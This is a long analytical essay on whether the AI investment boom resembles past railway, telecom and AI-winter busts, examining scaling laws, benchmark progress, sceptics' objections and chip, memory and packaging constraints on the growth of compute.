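In the late 1990s, investors bought shares in almost any company connected with the internet. Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cables to carry the traffic they expected and, according to Odlyzko, spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States.

Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces one version of the claim to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which said traffic was doubling every 100 days and cited UUNET, a large network owned by the telecom company WorldCom. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. At that rate, traffic grows about 16-fold in four years, compared with about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

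The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, and few outsiders had the data to see that growth had since slowed. It also confused supply with demand. In a later message, Odlyzko (2010) explains that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing their own network's capacity. Rivals that mistook this for traffic would have thought they needed to build much faster, which would have raised capacity further.

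Equipment makers lent money to customers who could not otherwise afford their products. Suppose a manufacturer lends a new telecom company $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make. It reports a $40 million profit, but if the customer fails and repays only $10 million, the manufacturer has lost $50 million. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young telecom company that went bankrupt in 2001. Such loans failed just as equipment sales were falling, so manufacturers lost money on both.

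The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002 (Pástor and Veronesi, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, 2009). American telecom companies' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers lost heavily, and WorldCom went bankrupt. Most of the new fibre was unused at first, but it later carried cheap internet traffic for other companies. Growth in American multifactor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital, rose from about 1% a year in the 1990s to 2.5% in the mid-2000s.

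### The AI winters

Government decisions ended the first AI boom. In 1954 a computer translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and American agencies went on to spend about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the agencies stopped funding the work. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government. He argued that its methods worked only on small, simplified problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly on real ones. Britain then closed most of its AI research programmes. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also cut its AI funding after Congress required it to support work with direct military uses.

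The field shrank less than this suggests. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of an important professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978.

Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, costly computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software, and the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

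Expert systems lasted a little longer. They could not learn, made absurd mistakes outside their subject and became too expensive to maintain. DARPA cut its AI funding again, and a Japanese government project that began with $850 million ended in 1992 without meeting its goals. Most Lisp companies failed. AI methods continued to be used in other software, often under different names. A logistics planner funded by DARPA reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the agency had spent on AI.

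### Why are bubbles easier to see afterwards?

Railways and the internet were as useful as their supporters had hoped, yet shares in railway and internet companies still crashed. Many economists blame irrational enthusiasm, but Pástor and Veronesi show that rational investors could produce the same pattern.

In their model, a few small companies try out a new technology, and investors watch them to learn how productive it is. At first, the technology's failure would hardly affect most people's wealth, so investors accept a modest return for the risk. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt almost everyone. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money across investments, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits.

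Suppose a company is expected to pay its shareholders $100 in ten years. At a required return of 5%, its shares are worth $61 today. Two years later, good news doubles the expected payment to $200, and the shares rise to $135. Adoption of the company's technology then becomes likely, and the required return rises to 12%. The shares fall to $81, although investors are no less optimistic about the technology.

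The economy adopts the technology if the expected gain in yearly productivity is at least

−ln(1 − κ) / A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in switching to the technology, γ measures investors' dislike of risk, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. A is somewhat less than the number of years the economy would benefit. With κ at 10%, γ at 4, A at 10 and σ at 2 percentage points, the expected gain must be at least 1.65 percentage points. Raising σ to 4 points raises that minimum to 3.45. The economy therefore adopts a more uncertain technology only after more good news about it. In the model, share prices rise and fall most for technologies that, like AI, are uncertain and spread quickly.

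Investors in the model can't profit by selling at the top, because they don't know whether adoption will happen. In 50,000 simulations they earned on average exactly the return they expected. The rise and fall appears when the researchers look only at simulations that end in adoption. Historians make a similar selection when they study railways and the internet but not technologies that stayed small, such as airships.

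The evidence for this theory is mixed. As it predicts, Nasdaq shares became about twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market between 1997 and 2002. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested the theory on British railway shares and found little support for it. Odlyzko argues that investors could have known by mid-1846 that there would be too little traffic, and one expert published the necessary figures that October. Campbell takes a middle position, finding that investors predicted dividends fairly well for the next few years but not beyond. Once he allows for short-term dividend growth, railway shares were no more expensive than others.

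The theory also does not cover why companies build too much or default on their debts, so it cannot explain 1873. If it applies to AI, the fall in share prices in autumn 2026 could partly reflect AI's growing importance to the economy, even if investors were not disappointed with AI. In that case, AI shares should have become more sensitive to the wider market before they fell, which researchers could check.

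### How similar is the present boom?

| | British railways | US railways | Telecoms | AI in the 1980s | AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of capacity | Traffic grew more slowly than track | Many lines had little traffic | Most new fibre was unused | Cheaper computers replaced Lisp machines | Demand exceeds supply |
| Life of main assets | Decades | Decades | Decades for fibre | A few years | About five years for chips, 20 for buildings |
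| Main funding | Shares sold to individuals | Bonds | Shares, bonds and supplier loans | Company and government budgets | Company profits and growing debt |

AI computing is now in short supply, which is the clearest difference from the telecoms boom. But British railways were also busy at the height of their boom. Between 1843 and 1846, passenger receipts at the ten largest companies rose 41% while their mileage rose 25%. Receipts per mile fell only when the lines approved during the boom opened. Today's shortage likewise shows that the chips already installed are useful, but there may not be enough demand for the capacity that AI companies have ordered, much of which will arrive from 2027 onwards.

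Payden & Rygel, an asset manager, argues that investors can now see demand for AI in the growth of computing power used to train and run models. Revenue from customers is better evidence, because labs pay for some of that growth with investors' money. Treating all of it as demand would repeat the mistake telecom companies made about UUNET's capacity.

Short-lived assets make a bust worse for AI investors. A railway built ten years too early could still earn money when passengers came, but a chip that has no customers for five years may never repay its cost. Later users would also inherit less from an AI bust, mainly buildings and power connections. However, a surplus of chips would disappear sooner than a surplus of track or fibre, so spending might recover more quickly. Lisp machines are a closer precedent for chips than railways are, because cheaper hardware made them obsolete while people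 still wanted to run the software.

Most of today's largest builders are much stronger financially than the railways of 1873, because they have profitable businesses that do not depend on AI. Oracle and the neoclouds are weaker. Noahpinion points out that AI revenue has grown faster than spending since the summer of 2025, when fears of a bust like 1873 were common. But it also says that the hyperscalers' borrowing has made any slowdown in revenue more dangerous.

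The damage to the wider economy would depend on who had lent the money. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues find in *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* that waves of bond defaults have hurt the American economy far less than banking crises. In 1873 bond defaults and a banking crisis happened together, partly because Cooke had used his depositors' money. Ahamed sees something similar in private credit, although most of those funds are less exposed to sudden withdrawals than Cooke was.

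AI depends on fewer buyers than the railways did. Thousands of businesses and millions of passengers paid for rail transport, while a few hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products. A change of plan at one of these companies could affect the whole industry, although AI labs have many customers.

AI research in the 1970s depended on a few government agencies for funding, which was a major weakness. Private companies and investors now provide most of the money, so a critical report like Lighthill's could not end the boom by itself. But private investors can lose confidence at the same time, as they did in 1873 and 2000, and governments would struggle to replace private spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

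AI could also serve its users very well but be a poor investment for the companies that build it. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls this a "profitability bust" and expects that if AI becomes a standard product, companies that use it will do better than those that supply it. British railway passengers, and internet users after 2002, benefited from investments that had lost many shareholders money.

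### What can four cases prove?

All four cases ended badly, but that is why people remember them. Britain also had a railway boom in the 1830s, and at its peak investors committed over 8% of a year's GDP. Share prices crashed, but construction continued, and Odlyzko finds that investors eventually earned more than they would have in the rest of the market. Including that boom makes a lasting loss look less inevitable.

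Four cases would prove little even if they had been chosen at random. If 47% of technology booms ended in a bust, there would still be about a 5% chance that four random ones all did. The four cases are therefore consistent with such booms ending well about half the time, and because they weren't chosen at random, they are even weaker evidence for pessimism than this calculation suggests.

Investors learned from the success of the 1830s railways to ignore sceptics, which made the next boom more dangerous. Investors who remember the bubble warnings of 2025 could make the same mistake about AI.

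The four cases are also a poor guide to timing. British share prices peaked two years before railway spending did, while American railway construction peaked two years before the panic of 1873. AI share prices could therefore fall well before AI spending starts to fall, or well after.

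## What does additional compute buy?

AI labs expect a model trained with more compute to be better, and they can estimate in advance how much better. Labs are willing to order chips years ahead partly because of those estimates.

### Scaling laws

When a language model predicts the next token of a text, it gives every possible token a probability. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

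Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful, and each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. The trends held over a more than millionfold range, and details such as the number of layers made little difference. A lab could therefore use cheap small models to predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

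Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that labs who followed this advice were using far too little data. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimate from their experiments.

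Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as many operations to calculate how each parameter should change. With a fixed compute budget, a lab can therefore train a larger model only by using less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as the budget grows, model size and data should increase in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

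Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 in the formula. If a lab has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The size term then falls by about 32% and the data term by about 28%. For Chinchilla, these two terms add up to about 0.25, while E is 1.69. Ten times the compute would therefore reduce the total loss from 1.94 to 1.86, or by 4%.

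*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a paper from Epoch AI, later found that these constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, and they had also rounded β too much. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these, ten times the compute cuts the size term by 33% and the data term by 34%. The correction strengthens the main advice, because the new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original ones implied about 70.

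That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would match its loss if trained on 2.6 times as much data. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would cost about half as much, a trade-off that a lab with millions of users would gladly accept.

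### Are the returns diminishing?

By the corrected formula, a lab needs about 50 times as much compute to halve the avoidable loss, which is the part above E. Halving it twice takes about 2,500 times as much. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If a lab's training compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute has, each halving takes almost three years.

A small reduction in errors can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a model gets one step in 1,000 wrong and a single mistake ruins the task. It succeeds at 99% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Halving the error rate raises those figures to 99.5% and 61%.

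Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the verdict on diminishing returns depends on what one measures. If each step fails with probability ε, the longest task that a model completes with probability q has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. At a 50% success rate and one error per 1,000 steps, that is 693 steps. Halving the error rate doubles it to 1,386, and halving it again doubles it again. The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling. The success rate on a task of fixed length can't exceed 100%, so each halving of the error rate eventually adds less than the one before. Both measures describe the same model.

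Fogelson and colleagues use this to ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets will catch up with the frontier labs. They will catch up on any measure with an upper limit, because better chips and methods bring everyone closer to that limit. In chess, for example, a stronger program can still beat a weaker one, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat any human player, so someone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for more compute.

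The same applies to the labs' customers. A company that uses AI to sort its invoices will stop paying extra once a cheap model sorts nearly all of them correctly, but one that wants AI to take over whole software projects will keep paying for better models as long as they can handle longer projects. Additional compute can therefore keep improving models without adding much to what some customers will pay. Investors care most about revenue, and Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how it grows with compute.

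### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

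The reports could be accurate even if there was no wall. The formula predicts that ten times the compute will remove only a third of the avoidable loss, an improvement users may not notice in ordinary conversation. The supply of good text was also a concern, but the reports didn't show that the formula had stopped working.

Evidence since then suggests larger pretraining runs still help. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute for initial training was still improving models, although a growing share of the gains came from later stages. The clearest example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Mythos delivered about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own index of many tests.

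Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the most likely cause is Mythos's size. Mythos is rumoured to have five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous Opus models. If Anthropic also used five times as much data, pretraining took 25 times as much compute, and the formula predicts a 44% cut in the avoidable loss. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier pace, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. This fits the idea that pretraining brings occasional jumps, each when a lab has enough chips for a much larger run, but two data points are too few to confirm it.

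### Three other uses of compute

Labs also found new ways to use compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which writes many intermediate steps before it answers.

Labs train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer or run the code.

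At first, a lab can increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget and pretraining takes the other 99%. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total, a hundred times as much roughly doubles it, and a thousand times as much makes it about eleven times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the lab's total compute. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from this one-time increase.

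Harder tasks also require more compute for reinforcement learning. An attempt at a ten-hour programming project uses far more compute than an attempt at a school mathematics problem, but the final check may still show only whether the attempt passed or failed. Labs can get more information from each attempt by checking intermediate steps, if a program can check them.

Compute also helps after training, when a model can use it to reason for longer about a question or attempt it several times. Fogelson and colleagues report that when a program can pick out a correct answer, the chance p of finding one in k attempts often follows the formula ln(p) = a × k^b, where a and b are negative constants. With a at −2 and b at −0.5, one attempt succeeds 14% of the time, four attempts 37%, 16 attempts 61% and 64 attempts 78%. Each step takes four times as much compute as the last, and the gains eventually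 shrink.

More attempts don't help with tasks that the model can never do. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR that a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Even unlimited attempts would then raise its success rate only to about 67%.

Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer, and Wiblin had feared this would make AI more expensive than people. He changed his mind after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that a model's successful work on METR's tasks had continued to cost about 3% as much as a human's, even as the tasks became longer. On those tasks, a model could think for roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. However, that would be a one-time jump in performance, and customers would no longer save any money by using AI instead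 of a person.

The best scores already require a lot of computation. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. That is too slow for conversation but fast enough for work such as checking code overnight.

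Many agents can also work on one project at once. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, though some of the difference is due to the better model. In another experiment, more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days and built a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

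The benefit of adding more agents depends on how easily people or models can divide the work. Suppose a project takes one agent 1,000 hours, and 50 of those hours are spent on steps that must be done in order. A hundred agents could finish in about 60 hours and a thousand in about 51, so the last 900 agents would save only about nine hours. A long proof suits this approach because agents can work on many parts separately and a computer can check each part. A project in which every decision depends on the previous one would gain much less.

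### How fast are models improving?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. Its 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and most came from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

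By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was succeeding on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. In 13 months, the best agent's success rate rose more than sixteenfold, from 2.5% to 41.3%, while its failure rate fell by 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A client who can use only finished work would notice the rise in successes much more than the fall in failures.

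Better models explain only part of this improvement. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Part of the improvement therefore comes from inference compute, since extra spending now buys more rounds of revision.

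AI costs were also much closer to human costs here than on METR's tasks. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the professionals had charged an average of $633 and a median of $200. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950. At Fable 5.2's success rate, that would fall to about $360. Better models have done more to make AI affordable for this kind of work than longer thinking could, because there was little room to spend more on each project.

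METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of work, mostly software. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long skilled people need for the task. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. Until mid-2024 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Since then it has doubled about every four months, which is about an eightfold increase per year. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had enough long tasks to measure these models properly.

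Larger pretraining runs can't explain that pace on their own. If errors per step fell in proportion to the avoidable loss, and training compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would double about every three years under the formulas above. That calculation is crude, since agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, but the gap between this rate and the actual one is so large that most of the improvement must have come from better methods and other uses of compute.

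Time horizons also look more impressive than they are in practice. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, so a 20-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to four hours at 80%. At the recent pace, the 80% horizon would reach 20 hours about nine months later. METR's human testers also start without knowing the software. Wiblin suggests that the person an employer would have to replace, who works with it every day, might sometimes need only a tenth as long.

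It is also unclear whether time horizons apply outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of these measures, combines about 40 tests using a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is. A model that has mastered the easy tests can still raise its score on the hard ones. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times as fast after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration, but none shows a slowdown in late 2025.

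At OpenAI, at least, compute kept growing about fourfold a year while progress accelerated. This suggests that the acceleration came from labs finding better uses for their compute.

### What do sceptics say now?

Sceptics' stronger objections concern AI models' reliability, their ability to learn on the job and the kinds of work at which they have improved most. Few sceptics still argue that progress has stopped.

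Models remain much less consistent than people with similar skills. Bengio and colleagues describe their performance as "jagged", because systems that answer expert science questions can fail to count the objects in a picture. Wiblin cites AA-Briefcase, a test in which models must do a month of office work from thousands of disorganised files. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's own finding that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in scientific work, such as overestimating how original an idea is.

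The reply is that reliability is improving too, and that customers don't always need much of it. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. A model attempts it for $3, a person checks the result for $20, and a person has to redo the half of attempts that fail. The average cost is $73, so the model still saves money. If checking costs $60, the average rises to $113, which is more than having a person do the task from the start. Unreliability is therefore a smaller problem in programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes, than in work where finding a mistake takes almost as long as doing the job, and it matters even more when nobody notices the mistake.

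A second objection is that models don't learn on the job. An employee gradually learns how a company works and what its customers want. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it has to rely on notes and documents that it reads again for each task. Labs do release new models every few months, and these can include lessons from earlier ones. In 2025 some critics thought that AI would not do significant jobs until it overcame this problem, but Wiblin points out that coding agents became useful at the end of that year without visible progress on it. This shows that AI can do valuable work without learning on the job. However, most of that work consists of projects that someone can describe in writing, so it is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on years of experience with the same colleagues and customers.

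The most important objection for the boom is that progress is concentrated where a computer can check the answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses these proofs in *The Mathocalypse*. Mathematics is close to an ideal subject for reinforcement learning, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model could manage a business.

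Experiments in running businesses have gone much worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also lose money, and this experiment used models from before the autumn of 2026. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of a vending-machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

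The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for the other side. No program can check whether a client would like an animation or a ring design, yet success on such projects has risen quickly. Either the skills that models learn from checkable tasks carry over to other work, or labs have found ways to train models on work that needs human judgement. But the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, and every project comes with written instructions, so it doesn't test work like running a café, which involves dealing with people and doesn't come with such instructions.

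Results seem even more favourable on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers well-defined office tasks from 44 occupations. AI judges prefer a human professional's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But AI judges can be too lenient. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on the Remote Labor Index, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the improvement on GDPval is probably real, but the scores may greatly overstate how good the models are.

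Labs could measure directly how far these skills carry over. They could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics alone, then ask human judges to score each copy on design projects and simulated businesses. If the scores rise with each increase in training, more compute should make AI useful in many more occupations. If the scores level off, more compute will mainly improve AI at work such as programming, where the labs already earn much of their revenue. The labs will then find it much harder to earn the trillions of dollars that the data centres require.

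## What could slow the growth of compute?

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total compute has grown about threefold a year and hyperscalers' capital spending about 70% a year. Labs rent their compute from that total, so they can't grow faster than it indefinitely. The total can't keep tripling every year unless spending and chip production keep up.

### How 70% more money buys 2.5 times as much compute

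Compute grows faster than spending because chips keep improving. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing power each year between 2023 and 2025. If spending rises 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more, purchases of compute grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5, a year. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold has grown at the same rate since 2024, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

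Performance per dollar may not keep improving by 49% a year. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the longer-run rate of about 30%, the same growth in spending would buy only 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before.

Even if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute will grow more slowly than it did in 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, roughly 13 million of them in 2025 alone, so the total roughly tripled. At that rate of sales growth, they would sell 33 million in 2026, and the total would grow 2.7-fold to 53 million. In 2027 they would sell 83 million, and the total would grow 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* already puts annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold.

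### How long can labs outgrow the world?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the 16 million then running, and all five labs used 38%. These estimates are uncertain. DeepMind, for example, could have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

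In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years if their compute and the world's kept growing at current rates. After that, the two companies' compute could grow hardly any faster than total production.

The date comes sooner if growth in world chip sales is already slowing. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the two labs' share would reach 30% at the end of 2026, 47% a year later and 74% at the end of 2028. If all five labs quadrupled their compute each year, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028. They won't get every chip, because Google and Meta need some to choose advertisements and thousands of other companies will bid for the rest. The labs' growth should therefore slow gradually, starting well before their share reaches 100%.

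OpenAI may expect this. It has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so its compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, but some of that increase has gone on higher rents.

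Once the labs have used up this headroom, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's sales of compute also quadruple every year. Even if each dollar bought 49% more compute every year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, roughly 6% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy.

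### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Limited chip production can slow the growth of compute even when companies have the money to buy more chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that power was the most common limit on new compute in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies. TSMC makes the logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging, which places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The output of AI chips depends on whichever is scarcest among logic dies, HBM and packaging.

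Chip packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The shortage eased within about a year as TSMC expanded, but it could return. A lack of packaging reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so packaging has not stopped them from growing quickly.

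A shortage of memory could slow the growth of compute. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large amounts, and Samsung has already sold all the HBM4, its latest type, that it will produce in 2027. Samsung expects the memory shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028 (CNews, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026). SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026).

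Factories can't switch to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without reducing their total output, because a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory moves a tenth of its production to HBM, its total output in gigabytes falls by about 7%, and phone and laptop makers have to compete for the ordinary memory that remains. AI chips also need more memory with each generation. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

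Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts deserve some caution. SK Hynix describes its production as sold out to 2029, but its signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026). But the contracts usually last five years, and customers probably wouldn't commit for that long if they expected memory to be plentiful soon.

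Logic chips were less of a problem at first because AI used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per chip rises about 1.6-fold a year, so increasing compute 2.5-fold a year takes about 1.6 times as many chips each year. If wafer supply stayed the same, AI's share would rise from 11% in 2025 to 27% in 2027 and reach 100% around 2030. It would get there sooner if newer chips used more silicon, as they often do, and later if new factories opened.

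Capacity has run short much earlier on TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest chips from Nvidia and Google. TSMC has run these lines at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC's second Arizona factory should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

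Chipmakers have been slow to expand because they have overbuilt before. More than 20 companies made memory in the 1990s, and repeated busts left only three major ones. After a post-pandemic glut, TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI spending took off. They are investing more now. TSMC plans capex of $60-64 billion for 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. That increase of roughly 20% is well below the growth in its customers' spending, and much of the new capacity will arrive only after 2027.

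A chip shortage slows the growth of compute without necessarily slowing capex. If buyers bid up the price of a fixed supply of chips by 20%, the hyperscalers report spending 20% more on chips for the same compute.

### Power, equipment and builders

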